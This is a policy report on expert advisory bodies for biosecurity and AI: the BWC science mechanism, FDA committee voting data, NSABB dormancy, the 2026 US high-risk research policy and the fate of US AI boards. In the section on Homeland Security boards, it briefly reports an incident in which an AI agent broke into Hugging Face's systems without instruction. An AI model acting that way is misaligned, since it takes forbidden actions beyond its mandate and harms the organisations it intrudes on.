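The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's board or inspectorate. Talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, and its members did not agree on another serious attempt until 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend, among other things, a mechanism for reviewing science and technology and another for international cooperation.

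Science academies have already tried the idea, and finding willing experts was evidently not the obstacle. In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste for two days to act as a scientific advisory body for the convention. They examined how AI affects biosecurity and called for continuous review of the subject.

Governments have struggled to agree on a science body for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Richard Guthrie, who has followed the negotiations for years and writes daily accounts of them, reported at the time that the working group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but had to continue into 2026. His *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes the disputes that remained in August. Some governments wanted the science body to report every year, while others wanted it to report only to the review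 conference held every five years. Delegates had long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but not on what should happen if one of them failed to declare a conflict of interest. Only the United States declined to join a compromise on geographical and gender balance.

How often the body has to report would affect whether it stays active. An annual report would oblige its members to produce something every year, while a report due only every five years would make it easy to do little in between.

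By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on the topics the science body would discuss and the make-up of its reporting committee, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had settled 93.5 percent of the whole draft, formally or informally. But the group works by consensus, so the agreed passages bind nobody until every government accepts the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

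The last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If it succeeds, the 2027 review conference could put the science body into operation. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the text to allow this immediately, because otherwise the next opportunity might be the 2032 conference.

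The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty avoided this problem by including a science board from the beginning. An advisory body written into a treaty is well protected, but adding one later gives every member a veto. In this case, many governments will accept the science mechanism only alongside the one for cooperation, so an objection to the cooperation mechanism can block both.

### When does planned dormancy work?

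Some advisory groups are inactive between crises by design. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets only when the government activates it for an emergency. The government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it and brings in experts suited to the problem, so different people attend for a flood than for an epidemic. A permanent secretariat in the Government Office for Science supports the group and keeps the arrangements ready between emergencies.

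WHO has groups that work in a similar way. Its emergency committee on mpox met for the fourth time on 5 June 2025 and advised unanimously that the outbreak remained an international emergency, and the Director-General agreed (WHO, *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025). By the end of July 2026, another group had met three times to decide which candidate vaccines to prioritize against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus that was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (WHO, 2026).

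Planned dormancy suits these groups because an outbreak or a flood is hard to miss, and it is clear who should call the experts together. The questions are also fairly predictable. Officials can prepare a list of specialists in advance and decide how to share confidential data with them. Other organisations follow the subject between crises, so the experts do not start from nothing.

Dual-use research seldom gives such a clear signal. A laboratory may spend years on an experiment before an outsider recognises the danger, and by then the results may be ready to publish. An emergency panel could review a finished manuscript at short notice, as the NSABB did with the bird flu papers, but another body would have to follow the whole field and warn of problems before a manuscript exists.

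The NSABB's gaps in activity do not amount to planned dormancy. Nobody has said which events would require officials to reconvene the board, and it has too little staff time to keep a roster, procedures and briefings ready. Planned dormancy would require the government to spend more on the board than it does now.

### Carrying on without the government

After the Department of Commerce terminated the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2025, its members set up an independent version. Scientific American reports that they agreed on and published recommendations for the Census Bureau. Other scientists were forming unofficial panels on vaccines and autism to rival the official committees, whose members Kennedy had replaced. A group of Moon researchers that was never subject to FACA kept working after NASA stopped funding it.

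An unofficial panel avoids some of the problems that leave official boards idle. Its members can choose their own topics and meet when they like, no agency can dismiss them, and they can criticise the government without worrying about their next appointment. On a subject like the census, where much of the relevant evidence is public, such a panel may give advice as good as the old committee's.

The members lose their place in the government's decisions. No official has to attend, supply unpublished data or explain a question in confidence. An unofficial panel also has no agency staff or travel budget, and it must persuade the public that it is balanced, because FACA's rules on membership and open meetings no longer apply. Barbara Entwisle, who chaired the official census committee, said she hoped that this administration or another would again create a structure for outside advice, so she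 evidently does not regard the independent panel as a full replacement.

An unofficial vaccine recommendation does not legally require private insurers to cover the vaccine free of charge. A rival panel can still influence doctors and medical societies, but patients may have to pay for the vaccines it recommends.

Former NSABB members who tried the same thing would also have trouble getting the kind of unpublished manuscripts and classified briefing that the government gave the board in 2012, and they could not safely discuss dangerous methods in public. They would therefore be least able to help with cases that need confidential review, but they could still usefully comment on general policy or published experiments when the official board was silent.

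### Which features recur?

The table compares the four bodies that have kept going, at least on paper.

| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Meetings | Staff | Latest output or activity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO smallpox committee | 1999 | WHO | One a year to 2024 | WHO secretariat | Report of the November 2024 meeting | Mandate continues; no 2025 report listed as of June |
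| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | First met in 1998 | OPCW | 39 sessions by spring 2025 | Secretary to the board | AI working group's report, March 2026 | Mandate continues; fortieth session was planned for May |
| German Joint Committee | 2015 | DFG and Leopoldina | Regular; four forums for local committees by 2024 | Own office in Berlin | Fifth progress report, November 2024 | Mandate runs to 2030 |
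| US National Biodefense Science Board | Law of 2006 | ASPR | At least two a year under its charter | 1.6 staff-years | New charter, August 2026 | Chartered; sought new members until 22 November |

All four bodies have some staff support, and each either must report to someone or does so regularly. The smallpox committee has the most fixed schedule and is the only one whose cases hold up other people's work. The OPCW board and the German committee have the most freedom to choose their subjects. Appointments are most clearly staggered at the OPCW, where nine new members joined over two years and the others could pass on what they knew.

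Some American bodies have stopped working despite having the same features. The US Preventive Services Task Force had a fixed calendar, the National Science Board had staggered terms and a duty to advise Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment had far more staff than any of the four bodies in the table, and the recombinant DNA committee once had a regular caseload.

In each of those American cases, one government or legislature could stop the body by itself. WHO and the OPCW answer to well over a hundred member states, and the German committee answers to two organisations that are independent of the ministries. These bodies may therefore have survived more because of who controls them than because of how often they are supposed to meet. The biodefense board, the only one of the four under a single national government, also has the least evidence of recent work.

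Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a fair sample, because bodies that survived are easier to find than similar ones that failed quietly. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a sponsor that values its advisers will give them staff and a regular meeting schedule, and would probably have kept consulting them anyway.

The best-supported explanation for why an advisory body keeps working between crises is that it has a caseload other people depend on. The smallpox committees allow a comparison over time, and the mechanism is easy to see. NIH's grant councils also have such a caseload, which gives them an advantage over the NSABB. But a caseload keeps a body active only if work must wait for its answer, so the body needs a formal part in decisions as well as a chance to give its opinion.

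## Do standing advisers do better than one-off panels or boards that decide?

Nobody has shown that standing advisers lead to better decisions than one-off panels or boards that review individual projects. The best figure comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which acted in line with 88 percent of its drug committees' votes between 2010 and 2021, but this doesn't show how much the votes influenced the agency. The evidence in biosecurity is thinner. One-off panels have answered broad policy questions at least as reliably as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose main advantage is that it can update its answers later. Stopping a dangerous experiment takes a body with a formal role in the funding decision, and the government's first such body reviewed only four projects.

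### What would count as doing better?

An advisory body could be effective in several senses. Officials might follow its advice, their decisions might improve, the advice might arrive in time, or the public might trust the result more. These aims can conflict. A committee that only endorses what an agency already plans will never have its advice rejected, but it won't improve the agency's decisions. A committee that deliberates long enough to get a hard question right may answer too late.

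*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reviews research on the FDA's committees and identifies four purposes for them: to give the agency information, open its reasoning to the public, lend it credibility and hold it to account. Most of the studies in the review measured something simpler, either how often the agency agreed with its advisers or whether members with ties to drug companies voted differently.

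Measuring whether advice improves decisions requires a comparison with similar decisions made without it. One study in their review attempted this for drugs approved between 1986 and 2009. Fewer safety problems emerged after approval when the FDA had consulted a committee, provided that the members had few or no conflicts of interest. This is encouraging because observers have often noted that the FDA sends its harder cases to committees, which should make the drugs they reviewed look worse. But FDA staff may also examine a drug more closely when they have to defend their analysis in public, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of that scrutiny from the effect of the committee's advice.

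Nobody has compared standing advisers with one-off panels or boards that decide in dual-use research. Such a comparison would be difficult because success means that a rare catastrophe does not happen, and in most years it probably would not have happened anyway. Officials also tend to call the NSABB when there is trouble, so comparing the years it met with the long gaps between meetings would not isolate the board's effect.

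Speed is easier to measure, but a fair comparison would need two bodies to answer the same question. Polls usually measure trust in an agency as a whole, so they provide little evidence on whether people trust a particular decision more because a committee discussed it first.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA's advisory committees are unusually easy to study because they vote on yes-or-no questions that the agency then has to decide. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its advisers in 22 percent of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than they were.

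*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021, with 298 votes that could be compared with a later FDA decision. The decision matched the vote in 88 percent of these cases. The agency approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees had supported, but turned down only 67 percent of those they had opposed. By this count, the FDA was more lenient than its advisers, the opposite of the earlier finding.

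Timing explains part of the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA did within a year of each vote. When Daval and colleagues applied the same limit, the agency had followed 85 percent of the positive votes on new drugs and 88 percent of the negative ones. The difference emerged later, as the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees had opposed. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

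A company can gather new evidence in 700 days, so the FDA is not necessarily overruling the committee when it approves a drug late. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers to review a drug again. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs, six of which they had first opposed. They supported all eight on the second vote, and the FDA approved them all.

The FDA appears to have agreed with its advisory committees less often recently. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against the vote after three of seven meetings in 2025, or 43 percent. The rate from 2020 to 2024 was 16 percent. But with only seven meetings, a single decision changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

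| Source | Sample | Period | FDA agreed with the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 voting meetings on drugs and devices | 2008 to 2015 | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 votes on drugs | 2010 to 2021 | 88% |
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 7 meetings | 2025 | 57% |

### Why agreement does not prove influence

Committees and the FDA both favour approval most of the time, so some agreement would occur by chance. Among the 207 decisions on new drugs that Daval and colleagues could match with a vote, the committees had supported 71 percent of the drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78 percent. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time. They actually agreed 88 percent of the time, which is high enough to show that they are related.

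Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency and its advisers may agree because the advisers persuade it, because they predict what it was already going to do, or because the agency organises the meeting to favour the decision it wants. A simpler possibility is that advisers and officials read the same trial results and reach the same conclusion. A drug with strong results would then win both the vote and the approval even if the agency ignored the committee.

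Even when a government accepts all of a board's advice, that may reveal little about the board's influence. In the bird flu dispute, HHS accepted both of the NSABB's recommendations, but one member thought officials had arranged the second.

Advisers can also matter when an agency rejects their advice. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no member of its advisory committee had voted for approval. Daval and Kesselheim describe the outcry among medical, legal and public health experts as unprecedented in the agency's history, and the drug largely failed on the US market. The committee's public vote made the decision much harder to defend, though the case would count as a failure of advice if one tallied only how often the agency agreed with its advisers.

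*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, gives a more cynical explanation for this pattern. It suggests that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy, and tries to protect its reputation by not reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The voting data are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show officials' motives.

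### Permanent and temporary members

The FDA also provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between standing and ad hoc advisers. Its committees combine permanent members, who usually serve for several years, with temporary members chosen for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups' votes at 88 drug meetings, where each group supplied about half of the voters.

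The FDA's action matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5 percent of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance. When the temporary members and the FDA disagreed, it was more often the temporary members who wanted the drug on the market.

The result does not support the idea that an agency listens more to advisers who stay for years. It is a limited test, because both groups heard the same presentations in the same room and could influence each other. The temporary members also joined a committee that already had staff and procedures, which a new panel would have to set up. Agreement with the FDA does not show which group was right.

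The FDA's advisory committees depend on both standing members and temporary specialists. In May 2025 a federal hiring freeze kept the agency from recruiting temporary specialists for a cancer meeting on four drug applications, and an agency insider described the session to BioSpace as "absolute chaos". Even a standing committee can lack someone who understands the disease under discussion.

### An agency that listens but seldom asks

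The FDA kept following its drug committees' votes but consulted the committees less often. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Public Citizen, citing a study in *Health Affairs*, reports that 55 percent of the new drugs the agency approved in 2010 had first gone to a committee, compared with 59 percent in 2011 and 6 percent in 2021.

In earlier years the share fell and then recovered. Studies that Daval and Kesselheim reviewed put it at 52 percent in 1999 and 24 percent from 2000 to mid-2006. After the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, an expert report urged the FDA to send every new drug to a committee. By 2010 the share was back above half. Officials may therefore treat the FDA's committees much as they treat the NSABB, turning to them after a scandal and losing interest as it fades.

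The law did not prevent the decline, evidently because it gives the FDA an easier alternative to holding a meeting. Public Citizen explains that the agency must either refer a new drug to a committee before approving it or explain in writing why it did not.

There are good arguments for holding fewer meetings. The FDA began consulting outsiders in the 1960s because it lacked the expertise to judge whether drugs worked, and it has since hired that expertise. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September 2025 that reviews of individual drugs were redundant and took a tremendous amount of work for the company and the agency. But Daval and colleagues found that disagreement stayed roughly constant as meetings became rarer. It would probably have become more common if the FDA had simply been saving its committees for the hardest cases.

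The decline continued under the second Trump administration. The FDA's committees met on 41 days in 2024 and 15 days in 2025, according to Public Citizen. Heather McKenzie reported in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when cancer advisers voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7 to 1 for another. FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members in a press release of 30 September and called the committees a cornerstone of its work.

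Nobody has measured whether drug decisions became worse as consultation fell. An agreement rate is misleading without a count of how often the agency asked for advice. A board whose sponsor follows all its advice but consults it once in two years has little influence on the decisions in between. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) quotes Daval as saying that committees can lend credibility to approvals "if used consistently". Daval and Kesselheim recommend consistent rules on which issues go to a committee, reliable wording of questions, enough time to deliberate and a thorough explanation when the agency disagrees.

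### Two panels that reported

The National Academies and the NSABB, a standing board, have worked on much the same question about AI and biology. A one-off Academies committee published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, less than four months after the government gave the NSABB its charge on AI and biological data. The committee concluded that the AI tools of the time could help design toxins and other relatively simple molecules, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The NSABB has yet to publish an answer, but the committee started work before the board received its charge, so their timelines are not directly comparable.

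The Academies' committee was more independent than the NSABB in some respects. The government chose the broad question, but the Academies chose the members and controlled the meetings. HHS appoints the NSABB's members, and NIH decides when the board meets. The committee also had time to study the subject in depth, while the NSABB's only public discussion of its AI charge was scheduled to last 15 minutes.

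A one-off committee is weakest at follow-up. One such committee's conclusion about viruses described the tools available when its members wrote the report, and AI has changed a great deal since. The government would have to commission a new study to update that conclusion. The NSABB could in principle revisit the question every year, but only if its sponsor called a meeting.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology continued after delivering its final report. Congress created it in 2022 to examine what biotechnology means for national security, and its commissioners included four sitting members of Congress. The report, published in April 2025, called for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years.

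The commission then stayed active to promote its proposals. Within days, its members in Congress introduced a bill to create a biotechnology office at the White House. By September, legislators had put about half of the recommendations into bills, and in December Congress passed more than a dozen of them in the annual defence act. The NSABB has never had comparable help turning its advice into law, because its members are scientists and other specialists who leave it to officials to act on their advice.

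The commission's success is a poor guide to what a dual-use panel could achieve, because much of its programme offered money and support to an industry, which attracts more allies than a proposal to restrict research. Legislators may also have already wanted some of the measures, and commissioners who vote on their own recommendations are not impartial judges of them.

The commission also took about three years to deliver its final report, although the law that created it asked for one within two. The NSABB has taken between one and three years over policy questions, so a one-off panel is not necessarily quicker than a standing board. But it does have a fixed task and a date by which people expect a report, even if the date slips.

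### The first federal review of enhanced pathogens

Policy advice of either kind doesn't settle whether a particular experiment should go ahead. HHS tried to address this question with an internal review it adopted in December 2017. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that scientists could reasonably expect to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A group within the department then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency.

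HHS lists four projects that the group has reviewed, fewer than one a year. NIH's scientific reviewers had approved two of them in 2013, before the 2014 funding pause interrupted the work. The group reviewed both in 2018 and let them continue, and they ended in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The group approved a third project with extra precautions, but the researchers later switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

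The third project suggests that review can change what scientists do even when it doesn't end in refusal. Other scientists may have avoided risky designs because they did not want to go through review, or withdrawn a proposal after an agency referred it for review. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on withdrawals, so nobody outside the government can tell how common they were.

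The caseload of four could mean that such research is rare, as the NSABB expected when it proposed a narrow threshold, or that agencies failed to refer projects. In January 2023, GAO found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed inconsistent interpretations, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing everything it should, according to *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The NSABB said in draft recommendations that month that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

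HHS could have settled the argument by publishing more, but three years later GAO found that it still did not consistently disclose how it weighed the risks or how many of its projects involved these pathogens. The public has little reason for confidence in a private review of four projects, even if all four decisions were correct.

### How the new review body is meant to work

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sends projects that might fall under its funding ban to the ITPRB, a single review body for every federal agency. Before applying for funding, the researcher must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous under the policy and confirm the answer in writing. If it might be either, the researcher and a review committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee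 needs at least five members with relevant expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and the agency sends both to the ITPRB.

The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. It must also have a procedure for finishing urgent reviews within 30 days, which agencies can request in emergencies or for national security reasons. Its main job is to make sure the project does not fall under the ban. The agency then decides whether to fund the project. The policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees with the recommendation.

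Several features of the ITPRB address weaknesses of the HHS review. The ITPRB must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. The HHS group depended on agencies to bring it cases, but the ITPRB can look for projects that researchers failed to declare by auditing up to 25 percent of their negative attestations, which are written statements that a project is not dangerous.

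The audit power may be small in practice. The policy allows audits but does not require any, and it caps them at 25 percent. Everyone who applies for federal life-science funding has to make a declaration, so auditing even a small sample could be a lot of work, and the policy gives the ITPRB no budget or staff.

The ITPRB's independence is also less secure than its name suggests. The agencies that set it up also fund the research, and its members will include government officials and outside experts in proportions the policy doesn't specify. Members have no fixed terms and no protection against dismissal. The policy does not mention FACA, although having outside members would normally bring the ITPRB under that law. If FACA applies, the ITPRB will need a charter like the NSABB's and will have to justify closing its meetings.

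### Does the review body exist yet?

Agencies had 90 days from the date on the policy to establish the ITPRB, so the deadline was 18 October 2026. The White House did not release the text until 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It is unclear whether agencies met the deadline. Many cases could not reach the ITPRB before mid-January 2027 anyway, because research institutions have until then to set up their own review committees.

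In June 2025 NIH suspended projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous, and they remain suspended until agencies issue their guidance and create the review mechanisms. Scientists who want their grants back therefore have a strong reason to demand that the government appoint the ITPRB's members.

The NSABB has no role in the new system, and the policy never mentions it, even though the ban's seven outcomes derive from the board's list. White House officials will review the policy at least every four years and will convene a group of agencies to follow developments involving both AI and biology, the subject of the charge the board has not answered. They could ask the NSABB to help with either task, but they are not required to.

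### Supporters and critics of the policy

Supporters like that the government no longer relies on a list of pathogens. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed the ban on experiments like the 2011 bird flu work. He argued for case-by-case oversight of the grey areas, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

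The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) thinks the policy defines several categories so broadly that it will hamper the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" on illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM represents scientists whose work the policy may stop, but its concern about breadth is reasonable. One of the policy's seven outcomes is a change in which hosts a microbe can infect, and researchers sometimes adapt a human virus to mice just to test a treatment. The policy exempts this work only if it could not have serious consequences for society, which is a matter of judgement.

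Much therefore depends on how the ITPRB distinguishes banned research, which carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, from research that could "potentially" produce one. The policy helps a little by excluding outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* urged agencies to adopt objective and transparent criteria. Without such criteria, the new body could repeat the HHS group's experience with "reasonably anticipated", but a loose reading would now ban a project instead of sending it to review.

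Other critics think the policy leaves too much power with funders. In an August 2026 essay in *The New York Times*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for binding standards under a regulator independent of scientists and their funders. The campaigning outlet The Defender reported her argument in *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. Chan also wanted the regulator to cover privately funded laboratories. The July policy strongly encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures but does not require them to.

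### A board that could refuse

Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The act would create the Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency. Other federal agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk research.

The bill would give the board's members much more protection than NSABB members have. The president would appoint nine people to four-year terms after considering names from the leaders of two congressional committees. The president could dismiss a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty or incapacity, and would have to report the grounds to Congress within ten days. Apart from the executive director, members would come from outside government, and nobody could join within three years of leaving a federal job.

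| | HHS review group | ITPRB | Life Sciences Research Security Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | HHS framework, 2017 | Executive policy, July 2026 | Bill, March 2025 |
| Research covered | HHS-funded | Funded by any federal agency | Funded by any federal agency |
| Members | Federal officials | Officials and outside experts; numbers not set | Executive director, five life scientists, two security experts and one biosafety expert |
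| Power | Advises the funding agency | Advises the funding agency | Approves or refuses funding |
| Position | Replaced by the 2026 policy | Due by 18 October 2026 | Not law as of summer 2026 |

Paul and Peters introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and the Senate referred it to its homeland security committee the same day. It had evidently not become law by the summer of 2026, when the government said in its policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation and Chan was still calling for an independent regulator. Members of Congress have since proposed a regulator for frontier AI that could block dangerous models, but those proposals have not become law either.

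The case for a binding board is strongest where the funder has a stake in the decision, because an agency that wants a project to go ahead can set aside a recommendation but could not set aside a board's refusal. The main objection is that nine people, five of them life scientists, would decide which experiments go ahead across a huge range of biology. The people who know most about a dangerous virus often work on it themselves, so rules strict enough to exclude every conflict of interest could also exclude much of the relevant knowledge. A mistaken refusal would be hard to detect, because nobody could know whether the cancelled experiment would have led to a vaccine.

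Binding power would also expose the board to the constitutional argument about Senate confirmation that the White House used against the National Science Board. Under the bill, a Senate committee would consider the nominee for executive director, but not the other eight members when they are first appointed. A president who disliked the board could use the same argument against those eight.

Finally, empty seats would do more damage on a binding board than they have on the NSABB, because agencies could not fund research that needed approval, however urgent, if too few members remained to vote. To reduce this risk, the bill would require the president to fill each vacancy within 30 days, whereas the NSABB has gained no new voting members since February 2022.

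## What has become of the advisory bodies set up for AI?

Most of the outside boards that the US government set up to advise it on AI have ended or become inactive, and the groups it has formed since 2025 consist mainly of officials. The most active panels of independent experts now serve the European Union and the United Nations. None of these bodies works mainly on misuse, although the EU's panel can warn regulators about a dangerous model without being asked.

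### The commission that finished its work

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018 as a one-off panel. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also served. The commission met in private until a federal court ruled in 2020 that FACA applied to it.

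Misuse was one of the subjects of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but not the main one. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that adversaries could use AI to spread disinformation, speed up cyberattacks and engineer pathogens. Much of the rest of the report dealt with competition with China and the armed forces' use of AI. The commission closed that October, as Congress had intended. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, then founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work, but the government lost its official source of outside advice on AI and national security.

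### A statutory committee with nothing scheduled

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is the closest thing the United States has to an NSABB for AI. Congress required it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It advises the president and a White House office on AI, with support from NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards institute. The department named the first 27 members in April 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

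On paper, NAIAC is in a strong position. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) requires at least two meetings a year and sets aside about $750,000 a year and two full-time staff, roughly five times the NSABB's running costs and ten times its staff. Congress exempted the committee from FACA's usual two-year limit, so the charter, filed in September 2024, runs for four years.

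The charter lists 13 subjects for advice, from American competitiveness to progress towards artificial general intelligence. One is whether the government is dealing adequately with safety and security, which could cover misuse but does not mention it. A subcommittee on law enforcement has a more specific duty to consider how to limit "potential abuse", but this concerns the use of AI by police and security agencies, so a criminal's use of a chatbot to plan an attack would fall outside its main work.

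The committee was productive for about two years. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of its work, includes findings on AI safety from May 2024 and advice from September 2024 on field-testing police AI tools. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, as vice chair and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as a member. Trade unions and civil society groups also had seats. People from the companies know the technology well but have a commercial stake in what the government does about it.

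On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) approved a draft list of ten priorities for the new administration. They hoped it would start a dialogue with the president's AI advisers, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). FedScoop reported that they presented the list as a way for the administration to achieve its own goals on American leadership in AI.

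No later public meeting is known. The committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no upcoming meetings when NIST updated it on 22 July 2026. It invited nominations but gave the names of current members only on request. Members generally serve three-year terms, so the terms of those appointed in April 2022 would have ended in spring 2025 unless the department reappointed them. The committee therefore appears dormant, though its charter remains valid until September 2028.

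The government has not entirely given up on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). According to NIST's page, members may have to advise on subjects in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, including international security. The House Science Committee was considering a bill to reauthorise the law that created NAIAC, as its briefing for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, shows. Lawmakers could use such a bill to explicitly require NAIAC to advise on misuse, but that would not oblige NIST to call a meeting sooner.

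### The Homeland Security boards

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the AI Safety and Security Board in October 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security announced its 22 members the following April. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and transport. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials.

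This board's mandate came closer to covering misuse than NAIAC's did, because the department counted attacks that use AI among the main dangers to infrastructure. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that contained separate voluntary recommendations for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. One was that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities.

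The board lasted nine months from the announcement of its members. It ended with the department's mass dismissals on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order that had created it. No statute protected it, and its membership was easy to criticise because executives had helped write advice that they would have to follow.

The dismissals ended the Cyber Safety Review Board too. Biden had ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents. Its members were federal officials and security specialists from private companies. The board produced three reports between 2022 and 2024, and the last severely criticised Microsoft for failures that let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. When the department dismissed its members, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone networks.

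The Cyber Safety Review Board had no special mandate on AI, but its method would suit AI-enabled attacks. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. A board that already had investigators, procedures and access to companies could have examined it. Nobody told the agent to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was not misuse, but investigators would need much the same evidence for an attack that somebody had ordered.

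A smaller and less noticed loss was the General Services Administration's advisory committee on government purchasing, which the agency ended in 2025, according to The Fulcrum. Around October 2024, the agency had added a second group to the committee to study how the government could use AI responsibly.

### Officials advising officials

Even before the latest groups appeared, the federal government relied mostly on its own staff for advice on AI. In September 2025 GAO described ten executive-branch groups that helped oversee or advise on federal AI work. Only two consisted mainly of outsiders: NAIAC and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump re-established the council in January 2025, and its remit covers all of science, technology, education and innovation. GAO did not list preventing misuse among the main duties of any of the ten groups.

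The interagency group on AI and biology, which the White House ordered in its July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research, also consists of officials. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* explains that the group matters because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it produces a design for a new biological agent. The only exception is work that involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy does restrict projects that plan to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer.

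The group's subject is important because AI may help an attacker most in designing an agent on a computer. But the group is asked only to monitor advances, not to review individual projects or recommend limits. Officials can share classified intelligence more easily than a public board can, but nobody outside the government is guaranteed a say. No findings from the group are publicly known.

Trump announced a more powerful group, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which is named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* reports that it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement,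 the report is due on 1 February 2027.

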